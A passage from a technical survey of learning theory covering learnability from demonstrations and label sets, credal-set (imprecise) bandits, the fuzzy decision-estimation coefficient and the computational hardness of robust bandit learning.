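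The paper's main theorem generalizes this observation. Suppose we form a new class from all intersections of up to $\ell+1$ hypotheses. The original class is learnable from demonstrations exactly when the new class is learnable from full sets. With finitely many labels, this means that the new class has a finite generalized Natarajan dimension. Hanneke and colleagues themselves proved the results for full sets and yes/no feedback with finitely many labels. They developed the others, including this theorem, with help from the AI models Claude and ChatGPT.

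An intersection is undefined at any input where the hypotheses have no label in common. The theorem therefore relies on older work on partial concept classes, whose hypotheses may be undefined at some inputs. If such a hypothesis is true, the inputs where it is undefined never occur. Alon, Hanneke, Holzman and Moran developed the theory in 2021 and proved that VC dimension still characterizes learning from independent examples and that Littlestone dimension still characterizes online learning, as *Online Learning and Disambiguations of Partial Concept Classes* (2023) summarizes. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the result for independent examples to any finite number of labels, using the Natarajan dimension. That extension is the case $\ell = 1$ of the theory for label sets. Some partial classes are easy to learn even though every way of filling in their undefined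 values gives an ordinary class with infinite VC dimension.

One direction of the main theorem has a short proof. Suppose a learner succeeds on the original class from demonstrations, and let the target be the intersection of $h_1, \ldots, h_r$. We take one label from each full set and give it to the learner as a demonstration. Every $h_i$ allows this label, so the learner's guarantee applies to all of them. If its error against each $h_i$ is at most $\varepsilon/r$, its answer lies outside the intersection with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The probabilities that the guarantee fails for each $h_i$ add up in the same way.

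The number $\ell+1$ comes from a fact about sets. Suppose a collection of sets, each with at most $\ell$ labels, has no label common to all of them. We can pick one set and, for each of its labels, another set that lacks that label. These sets, at most $\ell+1$ of them, have no common label. So whenever hypotheses conflict at an input, some group of at most $\ell+1$ of them already conflicts there.

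For the converse, the learner uses the demonstrations at a random half of the inputs to select candidate hypotheses. Because intersections are learnable, some short list of prediction rules contains, for any $\ell+1$ hypotheses, a rule that is right for all of them wherever they share a label. The candidates all allow the demonstrated labels, so this rule is right for them on the demonstrated half. A rule that is right on a random half is rarely wrong on the rest, and the learner discards any hypothesis for which a listed rule is right on the half but often wrong on the rest. Any $\ell+1$ remaining candidates therefore share a label at nearly every input. The learner then chooses a randomized prediction rule that has low error against every candidate, without trying to identify the true one.

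### The price of seeing only one label

This argument gives an upper bound of about $\varepsilon^{-\ell}$ demonstrations, for a fixed dimension and ignoring logarithms. To see where the exponent comes from, take any probability distribution over the candidates, and suppose that even the best label at some input is wrong with probability $\nu$. Among $\ell+1$ candidates drawn at random, the first allows at most $\ell$ labels, and each of the others can rule out a different one of these with probability at least $\nu$. The group therefore has no common label with probability at least $\nu^\ell$. To bring the error down to $\varepsilon$, the learner has to reduce the probability of such a conflict to $\varepsilon^\ell$.

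For an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ with $\ell = 3$, learning takes on the order of 100 examples with full-set feedback and can take on the order of a million with demonstrations. These figures leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the dimension.

Some classes do need this many. In the paper's construction, the inputs are the points of an $\ell$-dimensional grid with side $n$, and there are $\ell$ labels. A coin flip gives each point a main label, 1 or 2, which is always allowed. Any other label $i$ is also allowed unless the point's $i$-th coordinate equals a hidden number $t_i$. The demonstrator always shows the main label, so the learner gets no information about the hidden numbers. At an unseen point, every answer is wrong with probability at least $1/(2n)$. To do much better, the learner has to see a sizeable fraction of the $n^\ell$ points, which is a million points when $\ell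 = 3$ and $n = 100$.

The slow rate is a worst case, and other classes with the same dimension need only about $d/\varepsilon$ demonstrations. Hanneke and colleagues note that Joshi and colleagues had already shown that $\log|H|/\varepsilon$ demonstrations suffice for finite classes, up to logarithmic factors.

### Infinitely many labels and the agnostic case

With infinitely many labels, the generalized Natarajan dimension no longer characterizes learnability. For ordinary hypotheses, the DS dimension, named after Amit Daniely and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, does. Its natural extension to label sets fails once $\ell \geq 2$, because a large group of hypotheses can lack a common label and still cause few errors. For example, if all but one of them allow label 1, answering 1 is wrong for only that one. Hanneke and colleagues instead define a "packed" dimension, which requires many separate groups,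 each with at most $\ell+1$ hypotheses that have no common label, so that each group forces a separate error. The theorem about intersections still holds with this dimension in place of the generalized Natarajan dimension.

The agnostic case uses the same benchmark as online prediction, which is the best hypothesis judged on its whole label set. When the learner sees full label sets, the same classes remain learnable. This also holds for yes/no feedback if there are finitely many labels. When the learner sees only demonstrations, some learnable classes become unlearnable. One example is the one-input class {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}, which forces linear regret online. In the agnostic case, the learner's excess error on this class is at least 1/9, however many demonstrations it sees.

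### Why the bound on label sets matters

All these characterizations assume a fixed limit $\ell$ on the size of the label sets. If the sets are finite but can be arbitrarily large, no dimension determined by finite subclasses is finite for exactly the learnable classes. A dimension is determined by finite subclasses if its value for a class is the largest value, or the limit, over the class's finite subclasses. VC dimension and the dimensions above have this property.

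The proof divides the inputs into infinitely many blocks, with $j+2$ labels in block $j$. Each hypothesis in the class $H_j$ forbids one label at every input of block $j$ and allows every label in the other blocks. The forbidden label is 1 at all but finitely many inputs of block $j$, and the exceptions can be anywhere in the block. No learner can bring its worst-case error on $H_j$ below $1/(j+2)$, so $H_j$ is not learnable. Guessing at random achieves this error, which is small when $j$ is large.

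Combining a finite subclass of each $H_j$ gives a learnable class. For any target error, the learner can guess at random in all but finitely many blocks and memorize the finitely many exceptional inputs in the rest. If some dimension determined by finite subclasses were finite exactly for learnable classes, it would be infinite for every $H_j$, so we could choose the finite subclass of $H_j$ to have dimension at least $j$. The combined class would then have infinite dimension despite being learnable, which is a contradiction.

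This holds even when the learner sees full sets. It remains open whether a family of dimensions, one for each error level, could characterize learnability for finite label sets.

### How much of Kosoy's question this answers

In Kosoy's version, the learner predicts a set that must contain the revealed label and no forbidden ones. A learner that can do this can also name an allowed label by picking any member of its set, so the condition on intersections is also necessary for the offline version of Kosoy's problem. The bound $\ell$ does not prevent this conclusion, because Kosoy assumes finitely many labels.

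However, the condition is not sufficient. In the earlier class that allows {1,2} or {1,3} at each input, all intersections contain 1, so their dimension is zero. Suppose coin flips determine the label sets and the revealed label is never 1, in training or testing. At an unseen input, a correct set must include whichever of 2 and 3 is allowed and exclude the other. The learner can only guess, so it is wrong at least half the time. A dimension for offline set prediction would therefore have to be infinite for this class.

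The results for label sets depend only on which labels are possible, so they do not extend directly to credal sets. If a hypothesis only limits the chance of red, as in the urn example, every answer counts as correct. Such a restriction matters only if success depends on probabilities, as expected reward does.

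## A learnability test for choosing actions under credal sets

When a learner acts for reward and has infinitely many actions, the form of its hypotheses can determine whether it learns in a reasonable time. Kosoy illustrates this with two toy classes without randomness, one built from linear equations and the other from inequalities.

In the class of equations, each hypothesis is a vector $h$ with $d$ coordinates. It allows an outcome of an action exactly when a known equation, linear in $h$, holds for that action and outcome. Among the hypotheses it hasn't refuted, the learner picks the one with the highest maximin value and plays that hypothesis's best action. If the reward is at least this value, the round adds no regret, because the true hypothesis is never refuted and so its value is no higher. If the reward is lower, the outcome must violate the chosen hypothesis's equation. The remaining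 hypotheses all satisfy an equation that the chosen one violates, so the dimension of the space they span drops. The reward can therefore fall short at most $d$ times, however long the game lasts.

In the class of inequalities, actions and hypotheses are unit vectors, which form a $d$-dimensional sphere. The hypothesis $h$ guarantees a reward of at least $h \cdot a$ for action $a$, and the learner sees only the reward. Playing $a = h$ guarantees a reward of 1. But suppose the adversary gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$ for every action whose guarantee is at most $1-\varepsilon$. Each such action loses the learner $\varepsilon$ and shows only that $h$ is not within a distance of about $\sqrt{2\varepsilon}$ of it. The number of rounds needed to search the sphere this way grows like $\varepsilon^{-d/2}$, which is $10^{20}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $d = 20$, ignoring constants.

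The contrast depends on having infinitely many actions. Kosoy and Pathak note that with only $n$ actions, the standard bandit algorithm Exp3 has regret of order $\sqrt{nT}$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the hypotheses are. This is because Exp3 gets nearly as much reward as the best fixed action in hindsight, which gets at least as much as the maximin action guarantees.

### Linear constraints on the average outcome

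Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (a master's thesis, published as a journal article in 2025) extends the class of equations to random outcomes. Outcomes are points in a convex set, such as a ball. Each hypothesis is a vector with $Z$ coordinates. It requires the mean of the outcome distribution to satisfy certain linear equations but does not otherwise constrain the distribution. The equations are also linear in the hypothesis, but they can depend on the action in any continuous way.

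One of Kosoy's examples is a city that sets its traffic-light timings each day. Residents of one neighborhood make a fixed average number of leisure trips, which the city doesn't know. They split these trips between the beach and the cinema unpredictably, and the split may depend on the timings. The city wants timings that keep waiting times low for the worst possible split.

Kosoy's algorithm is optimistic, like the one for the toy class. It repeats the best action of the most promising plausible hypothesis until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a sizeable part of the plausible set. Its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of actions. Regret grows only as $\log T$ if there is a "gap", meaning that any overoptimistic hypothesis that recommends a bad action predicts mean outcomes at least a fixed distance from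 those the true hypothesis allows.

The bound gets worse when the solutions of the equations barely touch the set of possible outcomes. Kosoy measures this with a generalized sine of the angle at which they meet. Suppose the outcomes form a disk of radius 1 and a hypothesis confines the mean to a line. The sine is 1 if the line passes through the center, about 0.14 if it passes 0.99 from the center, and 0 if it is tangent to the disk. Moving the line by 0.01, from 0.99 to 1, shrinks the allowed segment from 0.14 on either side of its midpoint to a single point, so a small error in the estimated equation can cause an error 14 times as large in the guaranteed reward.

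An inequality can also be turned into a nearly tangent equation. Kosoy does this by constructing a class in which a special outcome absorbs the inequality's slack. The adversary can keep the probability of this outcome below about $3/T$, so the learner has at least about a 5% chance of never seeing it. If the learner never sees it, the search problem is the same as in the toy class. Regret is then at least of order $T^{1-2/d}$ for a $d$-dimensional sphere of hypotheses, or $T^{0.9}$ for $d = 20$.

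### A one-sided distance

The theory that Appel and Kosoy presented in 2025 applies to credal hypotheses of any form. It starts from the Hellinger distance, a standard distance between two probability distributions:

$$D(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_y\big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2}.$$

For credal sets, they use a one-sided version:

$$D(K\to K')=\max_{P\in K}\min_{Q\in K'}D(P,Q).$$

This distance is zero when $K$ lies inside $K'$. Suppose $K$ allows a chance of red between 0.45 and 0.55, and $K'$ between 0.4 and 0.6. Then $D(K\to K')=0$, while $D(K'\to K)$ is about 0.036. The asymmetry reflects what data can reveal. If the learner's estimate $K$ is right, nature is using a distribution that $K'$ also allows, so the data give no reason to reject $K'$.

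### The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient

To make the trade-off between reward and information precise, let $\hat h$ be the learner's current estimate, and let $v_{\hat h}(a)$ be the worst-case expected reward of action $a$ under that estimate. The fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient is

$$\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H,\hat h)=\min_p\max_\mu\ \mathbb{E}\big[V_h-v_{\hat h}(a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}\big[D^2(\hat h(a)\to h(a))\big]\le\varepsilon^2.$$

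Its parts are as follows:

- The learner chooses $p$, the distribution from which it draws its action $a$.
- An imaginary opponent chooses $\mu$, which assigns weights to the hypotheses $h$. The weights add up to at most 1, and both expectations use them.
- The difference $V_h - v_{\hat h}(a)$ is the regret from playing $a$ if $h$ is true and the estimate predicts the reward correctly.
- The constraint limits the opponent to hypotheses that the learner's actions would barely distinguish from the estimate.

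The coefficient of the whole class, $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H)$, is the largest value over all possible estimates.

Suppose there are two urns, drawing red earns 1, and the estimate gives each urn a 50% chance of red. For each small $\delta$, the class contains a hypothesis that one urn yields red with probability at least $0.5+\delta$, with no claim about the other urn. The learner's best strategy is to choose an urn at random. If $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the opponent can put full weight on a hypothesis with $\delta = 0.1$, for a regret of 0.1. A hypothesis with $\delta = 0.2$ would be about four times as easy to detect, so the opponent can give it only about a quarter of the weight, and it contributes only about 0.05 to the regret. The coefficient for this estimate is about $2\varepsilon$.

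The weights make the coefficient "fuzzy". An earlier version for ordinary hypotheses has a hard cutoff, so a hypothesis just beyond it doesn't count at all. Appel and Kosoy could not extend that version's algorithm to credal sets because they had no regret guarantee for hypotheses beyond the cutoff.

### From estimates to decisions

Their algorithm adapts an existing method called Estimations to Decisions, or E2D. Each round has three steps:

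1. An estimator turns the history into an estimate $\hat h_t$.
2. The learner draws an action from the distribution $p$ that attains the minimum in the coefficient, computed for this estimate and the remaining hypotheses.
3. After seeing the outcome, the learner sets aside any hypothesis whose total squared distance from the estimates so far exceeds a bound $\beta$.

The estimator must guarantee, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the true hypothesis stays within this bound. It must also guarantee that its estimates overstate the expected reward by at most $\alpha$ in total. The regret is then at most

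$$2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H)+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad \varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

A small $\beta$ implies a small $\alpha$ for ordinary hypotheses, but not for credal ones. Suppose the true hypothesis guarantees a reward of at least 0.7, the actual reward is always 0.8, and the estimate is always 0.9. The estimate is consistent with the hypothesis, so the distance between them is zero, but the estimate is too optimistic by 0.1 in every round.

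Appel and Kosoy build their estimator as a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor, who bets against the market's odds when they conflict with that hypothesis. The estimator sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds repeatedly conflicted with the true hypothesis, its bettor would keep profiting until it held more than all the money in the market, which is impossible. Another, pessimistic bettor profits when the odds overstate the reward, which limits $\alpha$ to order $\sqrt{T}$.

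For a finite class, the market achieves

$$\beta=\ln\frac{2|H|}{\delta}.$$

The logarithm appears because each hypothesis's bettor starts with a share of about $1/(2|H|)$ and its gains compound. For 1,024 hypotheses and $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is about 12 for any number of rounds. For an infinite class, the estimator uses a finite set of hypotheses chosen so that every member of the class is close to one of them. It enlarges their credal sets slightly so that at least one enlarged hypothesis is true.

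### The test and its gaps

Appel and Kosoy call a class learnable if some learner's regret is at most of order $T^q$ for some $q < 1$. This is stricter than sublinear regret, since it excludes a rate such as $T/\log T$. Their test has two parts:

- If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H)$ shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of $\varepsilon$, and some estimator has sublinear $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the class is learnable.
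- If $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon(H)$ shrinks more slowly than every positive power of $\varepsilon$, the class is not learnable.

The condition on the estimator always holds for finite classes. For an infinite class, a rapidly shrinking coefficient is not enough by itself.

The test is much less precise about rates. If the coefficient is of order $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and the estimation error is small, the upper bound on regret is about $T^{3/4}$ and the lower bound is about $\sqrt T$, or roughly 32,000 and 1,000 over a million rounds. If the coefficient is of order $\varepsilon$, the upper bound is about $\sqrt T$ and the lower bound doesn't apply. The corresponding lower bound for ordinary hypotheses is considerably tighter.

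Even so, the upper bound improves on earlier results in two settings. For Kosoy's linear class, the bound is now proportional to $Z$ instead of $Z^2$. No bound in the same parameters can improve on this, because the class includes ordinary linear bandits, for which regret of order $Z\sqrt T$ is unavoidable.

The other setting is tabular robust reinforcement learning, in which a credal set describes the reward and next state for each state and action. With $S$ states, $A$ actions, and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps each (here $H$ is not the class), regret is of order $H\sqrt{S^3AT}$, up to logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound was of order $H^2(SA)^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, where one factor of $H$ comes from a different reward scale. After adjusting for scale and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller once $T$ exceeds $S^7A$, which is 50 million episodes for 10 states and 5 actions.

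The full class of such hypotheses is too large to estimate directly. Appel and Kosoy replace each hypothesis with a simpler one, which consists of one recommended action per state at each step and a single inequality about the consequences of those actions. The replacement is true whenever the original is, and low regret on it implies low regret on the original. The inequalities are therefore manageable when there are finitely many states and actions, even though the learner has infinitely many randomized plans for an episode.

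### Why the test is not a dimension

VC and Littlestone dimension are whole numbers, and a finite set of inputs and hypotheses is enough to prove that either dimension is at least $d$. The decision-estimation coefficient is a function of $\varepsilon$, and learnability depends on how fast it shrinks as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. Computing it requires optimizing over every estimate, every distribution on actions and every weighting of the hypotheses.

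Ordinary bandits are a special case of robust bandits, so any obstacle to characterizing which ordinary bandit problems are learnable also applies to robust bandits. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (Brukhim, 2025) proves that no combinatorial dimension characterizes which classes of reward functions are learnable, even among finite classes. A combinatorial dimension here means a dimension whose lower bounds have finite proofs of the kind just described.

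Hanneke and Yang showed in 2023 that learnability is undecidable for some bandit classes, meaning that it can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of set theory. Hanneke (2024) recounts this result in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*. No test can therefore decide learnability for every class of robust bandits. This is compatible with Appel and Kosoy's result, which guarantees low regret only if a good enough estimator exists.

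Hanneke and Yang's example has deterministic rewards. Hanneke shows that a complete characterization is possible if the class includes every reward distribution with the specified means. This resembles a credal hypothesis that fixes only the mean reward of each action, except that the distributions cannot change between rounds. A class that is unlearnable under this restriction remains unlearnable when an adversary can change the distributions. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) covers a different case, in which an adversary picks a new mean-reward function from the class in each round.

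For narrower problems, a dimension can still determine how much data a learner needs. *PAC Learning with Bandit Feedback* (2026) gives one for classification from independent examples when the learner finds out only whether its guess was right. In the realizable case, the dimension gives matching upper and lower bounds on the number of examples needed. This is possible because rewards are sparse in classification, unlike in bandits generally.

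### Computation

Appel and Kosoy do not address how to run E2D efficiently, and it remains open whether a polynomial-time learner can achieve a $\sqrt T$ rate in tabular robust reinforcement learning. Kosoy and Pathak study computation for linear hypotheses and require regret to grow no faster than $T^{1-c}$ for some fixed $c > 0$. If sublinear regret were enough, any slow learner could qualify as polynomial-time by postponing its calculations until $T$ was large enough.

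The efficient learner covers the case in which actions and outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and linear equations relate the action to the mean outcome. The sine must also stay above a known limit. A simple version maintains an ellipsoid of combinations of actions and mean outcomes that it treats as possible. It chooses the action with the highest worst-case reward and plays it for a block of $n$ rounds. If the block's average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, the learner expands the ellipsoid to include it.

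Each expansion increases the volume by at least a constant factor, so only about $\log n$ blocks lead to an expansion, and each of these adds at most order $n$ regret. Every other block adds about $\sqrt n$ regret because of noise, for a total of about $T/\sqrt n$. With $n$ near $T^{2/3}$, total regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. The AI model GPT-6 Astra, working from the researchers' notes, improved this to $\sqrt T$, which is optimal up to logarithmic factors. The improved learner replaces the ellipsoid's sharp boundary with a gradual penalty and ends a block as soon as the accumulated penalty reaches a threshold.

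Small changes to this class make the problem NP-hard, so that a polynomial-time learner would imply P = NP or a similarly unlikely result for randomized algorithms. Any one of these changes is enough:

- The outcomes form a simplex, the set of probability vectors over finitely many possibilities.
- The actions form a polytope, such as a cube.
- The coefficients of the outcome in the equations depend on the action.

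The simplex is the natural choice when there are finitely many outcomes, so the hardness result covers many ordinary applications. In all these cases, even planning is hard, meaning that an agent that knows the true hypothesis still can't efficiently find the best action. Learning is then hard too, because an agent could plan efficiently by simulating an efficient learner against worst-case outcomes of the known hypothesis and taking the action from a randomly chosen round.

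Planning can also be easy when learning is hard. In Kosoy and Pathak's example, an action is a choice of $k$ points out of $n$, and each outcome assigns a number between 0 and 1 to every pair of points. The reward is the average of the numbers assigned to pairs within the chosen group. Each hypothesis guarantees that every pair within one particular group of $k$ points has the number 1. An agent that knows the hypothesis chooses that group and earns 1.

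Suppose the adversary shows the same network in every round, with 1 for each linked pair and 0 for the rest. If some group of $k$ points is fully linked, the hypothesis for that group can be true, and a learner with low regret must find a fully linked group. This is the clique problem, which is NP-hard. The difficulty is computational, because the first outcome already contains all the information the learner will get. Ordinary bandits can also be computationally hard even when little data is needed. Brukhim constructs a class in which two well-chosen queries always identify the best action, but no polynomial-time algorithm can find that action unless RP = NP, where RP is a class of problems that randomized algorithms solve efficiently.
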